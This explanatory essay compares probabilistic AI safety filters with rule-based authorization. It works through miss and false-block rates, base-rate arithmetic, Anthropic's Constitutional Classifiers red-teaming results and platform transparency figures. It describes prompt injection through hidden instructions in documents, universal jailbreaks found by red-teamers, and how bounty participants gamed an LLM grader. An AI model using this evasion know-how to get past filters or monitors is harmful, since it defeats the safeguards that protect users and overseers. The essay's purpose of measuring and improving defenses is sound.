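# Error rates of AI filters at scale, and whether permissions should depend on a model's confidence

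## What a filter estimates and what an authorization rule checks

An AI filter is a classifier that judges a request, a response or an action and either allows or blocks it. Companies that run chat assistants use filters to catch content such as weapons instructions and harassment. Increasingly, they also put filters in front of agents, which are AI systems that operate other software to send email, edit files or make payments. Authorization is an older way to control what a program may do, which engineers developed in the 1960s and 1970s for computers that many people shared. It checks whether someone with the power to permit an action has permitted it, and involves no judgment about what the request looks like.

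Suppose Alice works at an insurance company and asks its AI assistant to email a customer's file to an address outside the company. A filter uses the wording of her message, and perhaps the earlier conversation and the file, to estimate how likely it is that something is wrong. If the estimate is 0.31 and the company blocks only above 0.80, the email goes out. The filter has not verified that the sender is Alice, that she handles this customer, or that the address belongs to the customer's accountant and not to a competitor. It can only infer these things from whatever hints the text contains, though a good filter will pick up many of them.

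To apply an authorization rule, the software checks its records for who is logged in and whether that person has permission to send this file to that address. If it finds no such permission, it doesn't send the email, however sensible the message sounds.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that whether an action is authorized is a property of the deployment and not of the text. They compare it to the way a processor treats memory. The processor doesn't guess from the bytes whether they form a program it may run; it consults the permissions on that page of memory. The distinction matters most when the request isn't really Alice's. If a document that the assistant reads contains hidden instructions to forward the file, an attack known as prompt injection, then the attacker chooses the wording and can make it look like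 routine office business. Adding an entry to the company's permission records is a different and usually harder job. (If Alice has permission to send the file anywhere she likes, though, the rule will pass the attacker's email as readily as hers.)

### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A filter returns a number called its score, or confidence. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, returns a score between 0 and 1 and a separate yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, from harassment to graphic violence. In its developer guide, OpenAI advises treating the scores as signals for the application's own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions. It also warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the underlying model.

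A score of 0.8 means that eight in ten items with that score are harmful only if the filter is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies, and someone has to test for that. Accuracy also differs a lot between categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all cut-offs and is 1 for a perfect filter. The area was 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment in tests from the model's release in September 2024. None of the 13 categories covers sending a customer's file to the wrong person, so Alice's employer would need a filter made for that purpose.

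A filter blocks anything that scores above its threshold. If the company raises the threshold, the filter blocks fewer harmless emails but lets more harmful ones out. The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 requests to send files outside the company, 20 of which the assistant should not carry out.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unauthorized | 18 | 2 | 20 |
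| Harmless and authorized | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful or unauthorized, here 20 in 1,000 items, or 2%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of those items that the filter lets through, here 2 of 20, or 10%. The false block rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless and authorized items that the filter blocks, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the filter blocks, here 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%.

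Each of these percentages has its own denominator, and people make mistakes when they confuse them. A false block rate of 5% means that the filter blocks 5% of harmless emails, which doesn't make a blocked email likely to be a bad one. In the table, 49 of the 67 blocked emails, or 73%, were harmless. Harmless emails outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so blocking a small share of them produces more blocks than blocking a large share of the others.

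The residual failure rate is the rate of errors that remain after every filter in the system has acted. With a single filter, that is 2 misses plus 49 false blocks, or 5.1% of requests. This rate counts both kinds of error equally, so switching the filter off would lower it to 2%, even though all 20 bad emails would go out. But a false block may mean a phone call for Alice, while a miss puts a customer's medical history in a stranger's inbox. It therefore makes sense to report misses and false blocks separately and let whoever runs the system weigh them.

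### Subject, resource, action and grant

Deterministic authorization means granting or refusing access by checking recorded facts against a fixed rule. The current standard vocabulary comes from *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a specification from the OpenID AuthZEN working group. The subject is the user or machine requesting access, the resource is the target, and the action is the type of access. A request may also include context, such as the time of day or the location. For Alice's email, the subject is Alice's account, the resource is the customer's file, and the action is "send", with the outside address as a parameter of the action. The reply contains a decision that is either true or false, and the decision defaults to false if an error occurs during evaluation.

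The software compares the request with the system's grants, each a separate record that someone gave a subject a kind of access to a resource. The grants can be pictured as a grid, with a row for each subject, a column for each resource and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. Alice's cell for the customer's file might contain "read" but no permission to send the file outside. The software would then deny her request to send it, and anyone could look at the cell to see why.

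For an agent, the check belongs at a permission gate, where the system allows or blocks a proposed action before it runs. In the sequence Bhattarai and Vu describe, the language model proposes an action from a fixed list, in a structured format. A checker that is not a language model then compares the proposal with the policy, using facts such as identity and session. Trusted software turns the proposal into a real command only if the checker allows it. The model's prose is not an input to the decision.

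### Default deny, complete mediation and the reference monitor

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight design principles and is the classic source for two that underlie this arrangement. Default deny, which they named "fail-safe defaults", means that the system refuses whatever nobody has expressly permitted. They argued that a design mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person will complain, whereas a mistake in one that identifies what to exclude tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

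Companies usually set up a filter to block what it flags and pass everything else. Users will soon report the 49 false blocks in the table to the help desk, but the 2 misses may never be discovered. OpenAI notes that its moderation step can return an error instead of scores, and its sample code stops when that happens. If a developer's code only blocks flagged content, it will let everything through during an outage.

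The other principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also concluded that designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An assistant that checked Alice's permissions at 9 a.m. and relied on them all day would violate this principle if her manager removed her access at noon.

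The reference monitor is slightly older. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write his own programs. It proposed a monitor that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

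Anderson gave a Honeywell computer of the time as an example of failure. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a sort of reference monitor. But programs called on the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system could then be considered the real monitor, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. Intruders hired to test it had got in several times.

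Much of the difference between rules and filters comes from the size requirement. Anderson did not consider test break-ins good evidence of security. They can reveal flaws, but if the testers fail, the state of the system is still unknown. If a mechanism is small enough, people can examine every case. Nobody can do that with a language model used as a filter, so people always have to judge a filter by its behavior on a sample of inputs and report its quality as an error rate.

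Recent work applies the same idea to agents almost unchanged. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor mathematically as something that answers "Allowed" or "Denied" to each request an agent makes. The agent's request, the monitor's decision and the agent's receipt of it form a single step, so the agent cannot act in between. The monitor also keeps a state that it updates as the agent works, so it can, for instance, withdraw a tool after the agent has read something untrusted.

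These ideas guarantee less than people sometimes assume. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their own principles "serve best as warnings". The reference monitor depends on the system having correctly identified its users, and Anderson's panel left identification, physical security and the protection of communications outside the concept. Bhattarai and Vu claim only that a correctly implemented gate is guaranteed to block unauthorized actions, so a user with permission to send email can still send harmful email. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in AI agents, gives the example of an agent with permission to read a mailbox. The agent can use that permission to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, and the permission check gives the same result in both cases. A filter that examines content can help distinguish between these uses.

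### Repeatable and correct

The word "deterministic" causes confusion because engineers also apply it to language models in a different sense, to mean that the same input always produces the same output. In practice, most hosted models are not deterministic in this sense, even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word).

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to the way servers group requests. Computers round off when they add, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> as 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects the order of additions, so other people's requests can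 change one person's answer. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs.

Decisions about safety vary as well. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model's decision whether to refuse a request changed when only the random seed differed. The mean flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the paper leaves open whether larger ones are more consistent.

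Engineers can remove the variation that comes from batching by fixing the order of the arithmetic, but this slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version and about 34% on average for LMSYS's own. Reproducible scores help anybody who has to investigate a decision afterwards. But a filter that scored Alice's email at 0.31 on Monday will score the identical email at 0.31 on Friday, and if the assistant should never have sent it, the filter is wrong on both days. An attacker may benefit, since a wording that got through once will get through again.

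A fixed rule can also be consistently wrong. If Alice changed departments in March and nobody removed her permission, the check will still approve every request that relies on it. The error is in one record, which somebody can find and correct, and the correction applies to every later request.

Combining a filter with an authorization rule can make an estimate look like a rule. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent about to call an outside service with material that draws on two earlier messages. The policy forbids the call if either message refers to a certain company, and a classifier judges whether they do. Suppose the probability is 0.40 for each message and the two are independent. If a threshold of 0.50 is applied to each message separately, both count as "no" and the call goes ahead, although the chance that at least one refers to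 the company is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.64. The paper proposes combining the probabilities before applying a threshold. This is an improvement, but the result is still an estimate, even though the rule itself contains no mistake in either version.

A true-or-false answer is thus weak evidence of what produced it. The specification by Gazitt and colleagues deliberately leaves open how the deciding component works internally, and nothing in it seems to stop a vendor from using a classifier there. Anyone who relies on such a system has to measure how many errors remain after every filter has acted. They also have to settle which decisions can be based on a score and which should wait for a recorded grant. That depends partly on the measured error rate and partly on how much harm a single error would do.

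## Measuring how often a filter fails

Alice's employer could find every false block by reading the 67 emails that its filter stopped and noting which 49 were harmless. The misses are harder to find because they are among the 933 emails that went out. Somebody who read a random 100 of those would have about a 20% chance of seeing at least one of the two bad ones. They would also have to recognize it, which is difficult if the address looks like an accountant's.

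The rarer attacks are, the harder it is to measure a filter's miss rate from real traffic. Suppose one request in 10,000 to a chat assistant is an attack and the filter misses 5% of attacks. Then one request in 200,000 is a missed attack, and the company would have to check about two million requests to find ten. Evaluators therefore usually assemble a set of attacks. They take labelled examples from public datasets, have a language model write synthetic ones, or pay people to try to break the system (red-teaming). Each method gives a miss rate for the attacks in that set, which may differ from the ones real attackers send.

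### Anthropic's tests in 2025

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that the AI company Anthropic built to stop people from getting weapons information out of its Claude models. They are a useful example because Anthropic has published a lot about how it tested them. The filters mainly target jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers when it should refuse. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field.

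Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the first version of the filters, reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude without the filters and 4.4% with them. Claude itself refused the other 14%, so the 4.4% is the failure rate of the model and the filters together. Of the attacks that got past the model, about 5% (4.4 in 86) also got past the filters, which is closer to the filters' own miss rate.

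In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) made such prompts by combining known jailbreak techniques, ciphers and translations to seek answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. They removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, since a prompt that doesn't work on an unprotected model can't test a filter. They also set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the filters' training data. Without a held-out set, a good result may only mean that the filter catches the techniques it was trained on.

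The removal step greatly affects the result. Sharma and colleagues also tested a sample of prompts from human red-teamers without that step. Only about 16% worked even on the model with no safety training, probably because people had reworded the questions so much that they no longer asked for the same thing. With both filters on, 0.5% worked. Most of these prompts would have failed anyway, so this rate can't be compared directly with 4.4%, which is about nine times higher. Counting only the prompts that could work, the figure is about 3%.

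The human red-teaming was done on a prototype, not on the system Anthropic proposed to deploy. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000, and nobody found a single jailbreak that got all ten questions answered. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical. The later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference of 19 conversations that Anthropic said was not statistically significant. The red-teaming result and the 0.38-point increase shouldn't be read as the two error rates of one filter, because both rates have to come from the same system at the same threshold.

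Anthropic then ran a week-long public demo in February 2025. The 339 participants who got at least one question answered spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, in which a filter that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a filter that uses more. On real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000.

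Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so this figure is not quite a false block rate. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused and do not report how many of those were harmless. If half were attacks, the false block rate would be about 0.025%. The flag rate is still a useful ceiling, because the false block rate must be lower than the flag rate as long as the filter flags attacks more often than it flags traffic in general.

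The summary also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the older figure was an increase in refusals per conversation and the newer one is a share of queries. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt and deployed the older design, which refused 0.073% of production queries. The drop from that rate is about a third. Two intermediate versions had lower flag rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

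Anthropic again paid red-teamers to look for misses, this time using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of details taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. An attack was a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the eight questions answered at that level. The red-teamers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, over an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

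The figure of 1 in 198,000 is better read as a measure of how much work it takes to find a serious hole in the filter than as a miss rate. The numerator is a number of attack methods, while the denominator is a number of queries, and a red-teamer can send hundreds of queries while working out one method. A method that got only five questions answered would not be counted, even though the filter had let through five detailed answers about weapons. The filter also misses the one successful attack on most of the questions, so anyone who has that method doesn't need another 198,000 tries.

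Cunningham and colleagues also report a figure closer to a miss rate. They tested a low-compute first-stage filter on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. That is almost 3,000 times higher than 1 in 198,000, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because this test covered one component rather than the full system.

Cunningham and colleagues also limited the denominator to queries from users whom the filter refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. This is reasonable, but a stricter filter will refuse more users that often, which enlarges its denominator and makes its rate look lower.

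### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems by vulnerabilities per thousand attempts and conclude that the production version is the most robust. The table gives their counts, with exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated from those counts. The exchange classifier is a single filter that reads each answer together with the request.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 | 95% interval per 1,000 |
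|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

The Poisson distribution describes how many rare events occur by chance over many attempts. If the expected number is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k is e<sup>−μ</sup>μ<sup>k</sup>/k!. For the production version, k is 1. The upper limit is the μ at which one event or none would occur only 2.5% of the time, so e<sup>−μ</sup>(1 + μ) = 0.025 and μ is 5.57. The lower limit is the μ at which one event or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − e<sup>−μ</sup> = 0.025 and μ is 0.025. Dividing both by 198 gives the limits per thousand attempts. The upper limit is about 220 times the lower one, as expected with a single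 event.

All four intervals include a rate of 0.015 per thousand, so they all overlap. Intervals can overlap a little even when two rates really differ, so a direct comparison of the oldest and newest systems is useful. Together they had 14 vulnerabilities, and the newest received 22% of their combined attempts. If the two were equally easy to break, the newest would have one vulnerability or none about 15% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

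The evidence that the newer designs as a group improved on the old one is somewhat better. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, while the old one had 13 in 695,000. A split at least this favourable to the newer designs would happen by chance about 4.5% of the time, but the comparison is less convincing because it was chosen after seeing the counts. The order among the three is very fragile, since one more vulnerability in the production version would have doubled its rate to 0.0101 and moved it from first place to third.

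The intervals also don't account for differences between the campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their grading lists. The extra help and higher reward could make a system look weaker than an equally strong one from an earlier campaign, while harder questions could make it look stronger. The bounty campaign on the two-stage version found no jailbreak that got answers to all the questions as detailed as an unprotected model's, but expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

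### When a test finds no failures

A filter that passes every test still has an unknown miss rate. Suppose it misses each attack with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of no misses in n attacks is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Under this result, known as the rule of three, one can be 95% confident that a filter with no misses in n independent attacks has a miss rate below about 3/n.

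So 300 attacks without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%. To claim that a filter misses fewer than one attack in 2,000, a tester needs 6,000 attacks without a miss. If there is a single miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the tester needs about 9,500 attacks. (These bounds put the whole 5% on one side. The intervals in the table put 2.5% on each side, so their upper limits are a bit higher.)

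In the 2025 bug bounty, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. If each participant counts as one trial, the rule implies that up to 3/183, or 1.6%, of similar people might have succeeded. In the public demo, 1 of 339 participants did, or 0.3%. The demo used a different version of the filters and counted participants differently, but its rate is well below the bounty's upper bound. Counting each query as a trial would have given a much lower but misleading bound, because thousands of queries from one person are mostly variations on a few ideas.

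### Attempts that are not independent

Synthetic tests have the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues aimed their synthetic attacks at ten questions, and some questions are much easier to get answered than others. In the bug bounty, four reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest question, and over 30 contained one to the easiest. Attacks on the same question therefore tend to succeed or fail together, so a tester learns less from another attack on the same question than from an attack on a new one.

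Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. If 10,000 prompts are spread evenly over ten questions, m is 1,000. If ρ were 0.05, a modest value chosen for illustration, the 10,000 prompts would give about as much information as 200 independent ones. The margin of error around the 4.4% would then be about 3 percentage points instead of 0.4. Narrowing it would take more questions, because more prompts on the same ten would hardly help.

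### Wrong labels

Testing a filter requires accurate labels, especially when the filter rarely makes errors. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 requests labelled as attacks in a test set are actually harmless. A perfect filter will let those 10 through, so its measured miss rate will be 1%.

A language model used as a grader also makes mistakes. In the public demo, Anthropic's grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. Errors of this size would matter if the filter's miss rate were 0.5%, but not if it were 20%. People can also learn to exploit a grader. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful bounty participants had often written very long answers that collected points through their length, or had reworded a question into something innocuous. They concluded that the grading,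 rather than the filters, seemed to be the weakest part of the system.

Independent researchers have had similar trouble. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) manually checked 40 answers that had counted as harmful under a standard benchmark. Only 3 met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them. The researchers therefore report how often a filter detects an attack prompt, and make no claim about how much harm it prevents.

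### Test sets that differ from real use

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guard models, which are language models trained as filters. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones that Young wrote. One explanation is that its training data included the public prompts or others much like them, though Young notes that the study can't prove this.

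These are overall accuracies, though, and the two sets have different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a filter that blocked nothing would score 38% on the first set and 7% on the second. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but almost all of that drop comes from this difference, since Young's totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard did perform worse on the new set, where it caught about a third of the harmful prompts, compared with about 90% in the public set.

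Some of the new prompts are also debatable. One published example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), a question many people would want an assistant to answer. The study is a single-author preprint and 145 prompts is a small set, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

Tehabsim and colleagues separate the two kinds of error more carefully. They tested filters that read a language model's internal activity, using four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set each filter's threshold to block 5% of prompts from a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied the filter to harmless prompts from real users. One filter, MTK, blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the model. Chance could explain part of the increase because they set the threshold on only 200 prompts, but they calculated that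 it would rarely raise the rate above about 9%.

Setting the threshold again using real-user prompts lowered MTK's false block rate on the Llama-2 model from 23.6% to 5.4%, but it also lowered the average detection rate across twelve kinds of attack from 96.5% to 57.0%. Someone who tested only the curated prompts and the attacks could have reported a false block rate of about 5% and a detection rate of 96.5%, but MTK did not achieve both on real traffic at either threshold.

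The average also hides large differences between attacks. One attack adds a string of odd-looking text to a harmful request. At the new threshold, MTK caught 11.4% of these prompts on Llama-2, 0.2% on Llama-3 and all of them on Mistral. Yet it ranked them well on Llama-2, scoring a random attack prompt above a random harmless one 94% of the time. Most of the attack prompts scored just below the threshold, so letting the false block rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6% would have raised detection from 11.4% to 100%. Measures of how well a filter ranks prompts don't show this, so Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting detection separately for each kind of attack at a stated false block rate.

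These are research filters on fairly old models, and their results don't carry over directly to Anthropic's filters. A filter can also refuse less often in production than its threshold was set to allow. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chats, and in production they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries.

Updating a filter can change its error rates. MTK compares each prompt with a stored set of harmless and harmful examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the harmful examples with ones resembling the odd-text attack, detection of that attack on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change worsened detection of both the odd-text attack and the others. A company that patches its filter after an incident therefore needs to repeat the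 whole test, including the attacks the filter used to catch.

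## From an error rate to a number of errors

A company can estimate how many errors its filter will make in a day from the filter's miss rate, its false block rate, the number of items it judges that day (the volume), and the prevalence.

misses = volume × prevalence × miss rate

false blocks = volume × (1 − prevalence) × false block rate

Only harmful items can become misses, and their number is volume times prevalence. False blocks can come only from the remaining items, which are harmless. For the 1,000 requests at Alice's company, the formulas give 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2 misses and 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 49 false blocks, as in the earlier table.

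### A billion messages a day

Suppose a chat service handles a billion messages a day, one in 100,000 is harmful, and the filter misses 5% of the harmful ones. These three figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that the filter flags 0.05% of all messages, the rate Anthropic measured on its own traffic.

| Quantity | Calculation | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|
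| Harmful | 1,000,000,000 × 0.00001 | 10,000 |
| Harmful and let through | 10,000 × 0.05 | 500 |
| Harmful and blocked | 10,000 − 500 | 9,500 |
| Flagged | 1,000,000,000 × 0.0005 | 500,000 |
| Harmless and blocked | 500,000 − 9,500 | 490,500 |

Only 9,500 of the 500,000 flags (1.9%) are correct. The filter catches 95% of harmful messages and blocks only 0.049% of harmless ones (490,500 of 999,990,000), but it still makes about 52 false blocks for every correct one. If each check took a minute, checking every flag would take more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day, and they still wouldn't see the 500 harmful messages the filter missed.

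### The base-rate problem

Treating a flag as probably correct because the filter has low error rates is called the base-rate fallacy, "base rate" being another word for prevalence. The correct share comes from Bayes' rule:

share of flags that are correct = prevalence × (1 − miss rate) ÷ [prevalence × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false block rate]

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. He argued that, contrary to earlier thinking, the false alarm rate limits how well such software performs. In a later version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he added that for a substantial share of alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate must be so low that it may sometimes be unattainable.

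The same is true in the billion-message example. If the filter caught every harmful message and its false block rate stayed the same, the share of correct flags would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Halving the false block rate would raise it to 3.7%. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could block only about one harmless message in 105,000, roughly a fiftieth of its current rate.

Prevalence has just as strong an effect. The next table varies only the prevalence and keeps the volume at a billion, the miss rate at 5% and the false block rate at 0.049%.

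| Prevalence | Misses | False blocks | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 490,500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 490,500 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 490,500 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 490,000 | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 500,000 | 485,600 | 95% |

The number of false blocks barely changes, because nearly all messages are harmless in every row. Misses rise in proportion to prevalence, so the filter lets through the largest number of harmful messages in the row where a flagged message is most likely to be harmful.

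The delivery company DoorDash has a service near the bottom of this range. In *SafeChat*, a conference talk about the company's filters, Pereira says that customers and couriers exchange over 4 million chat messages a day and that a "small single-digit percent" are unsafe. If that means 2% and DoorDash used the filter from the example, the filter would miss 4,000 unsafe messages and wrongly block about 1,900 safe ones a day, and 98% of its flags would be correct. With a 250th of the chat service's traffic, DoorDash would have eight times as many misses.

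Prevalence can also change while the filter stays the same. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and attributes the increase to world events. That is a rise of about a third. If the number of harmful posts reaching a filter rose by as much and its miss rate didn't change, the filter would let through about a third more harmful posts.

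A filter can be useful even if only 1.9% of its flags are correct. Harmful messages are 1,900 times as common among flagged messages as in all traffic, so a flag is a good reason to look more closely, but not to close someone's account. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for break-in alarms, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them makes the system useless. It proposes policies that involve waiting before responding.

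### The chance of at least one error

An agent may need permission for hundreds of actions in a single task, and one false block can stop the task. If each action independently has probability p of being falsely blocked, the probability of no false blocks in n actions is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

A later section describes a real system with a false block rate of 0.4%. At that rate, the chance of at least one false block in a task with 200 harmless actions is 1 − 0.996<sup>200</sup>, or 55%. The expected number of false blocks per task is 200 × 0.004 = 0.8, which is higher than 0.55 because some tasks have two or more.

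| Harmless actions in the task | Expected false blocks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 750 | 3 | 95% |

The last row is the rule of three in reverse, since 3/750 is 0.4%.

Unlike the expected number, the formula is correct only if errors are independent. If the filter wrongly blocks one kind of command, an agent that uses that command repeatedly will get several false blocks in one task and none in others, so fewer than 55% of tasks will have a false block.

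### How many messages real services handle

A billion messages a day is less than the largest chat service receives. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, about 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At the rates in the example, that volume would produce 1,250 misses and 1.25 million flags a day. (This only scales up the example. ChatGPT's actual prevalence and error rates may be very different.)

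The current number is probably higher. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* (2026) lists 2.5 billion as the latest daily figure OpenAI has disclosed. But it also reports that ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users in August 2026, up from about 700 million in July 2025. If weekly users still send an average of about 3.6 messages a day, the daily total is now around 3.6 billion. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people who joined since October 2025 sent 50% more messages a day after six months than when they signed up, though new users may send fewer than older ones did.

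### Error rates that platforms publish

Social media companies have run filters on a similar scale for years, and Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report, in the European Commission's words, "the accuracy and rate of error of their automated content moderation systems". A common template for these reports took effect in July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to use it, which cover eight platforms from July to December 2025.

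Filling in the template requires three measures. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Precision is the share of blocks that are correct, which was 1.9% in the billion-message example. Recall is the share of violating items that the filter catches, so the miss rate is 100% minus recall.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
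| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

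The platforms reported the first three columns. The last is calculated from them, assuming that all three describe the same set of items. If s is the share of items that break the rules, misses make up s × (1 − recall) of the set and false blocks make up s × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Together these must equal 1 − accuracy. For TikTok, this gives s × (0.062 + 0.023) = 0.082, so s is about 0.96.

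TikTok's figures therefore can't describe all uploads, unless nearly everything people post there breaks the rules. They probably describe items TikTok had already identified as suspect. Social Media Today, a trade site, reports that in the same six months TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, which matches TikTok's recall figure. If the two are the same measurement, TikTok's "misses" are items its staff removed instead, and violating videos that nobody found aren't counted.

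The test sets differ too much to rank the platforms by precision. As in the earlier table, the same filter has much higher precision on a set where three-quarters of items break the rules than on one where 1% do. Snapchat's figures can't all come from one set of items, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, which is higher than the accuracy it gives. Snapchat may have averaged over countries or used different samples.

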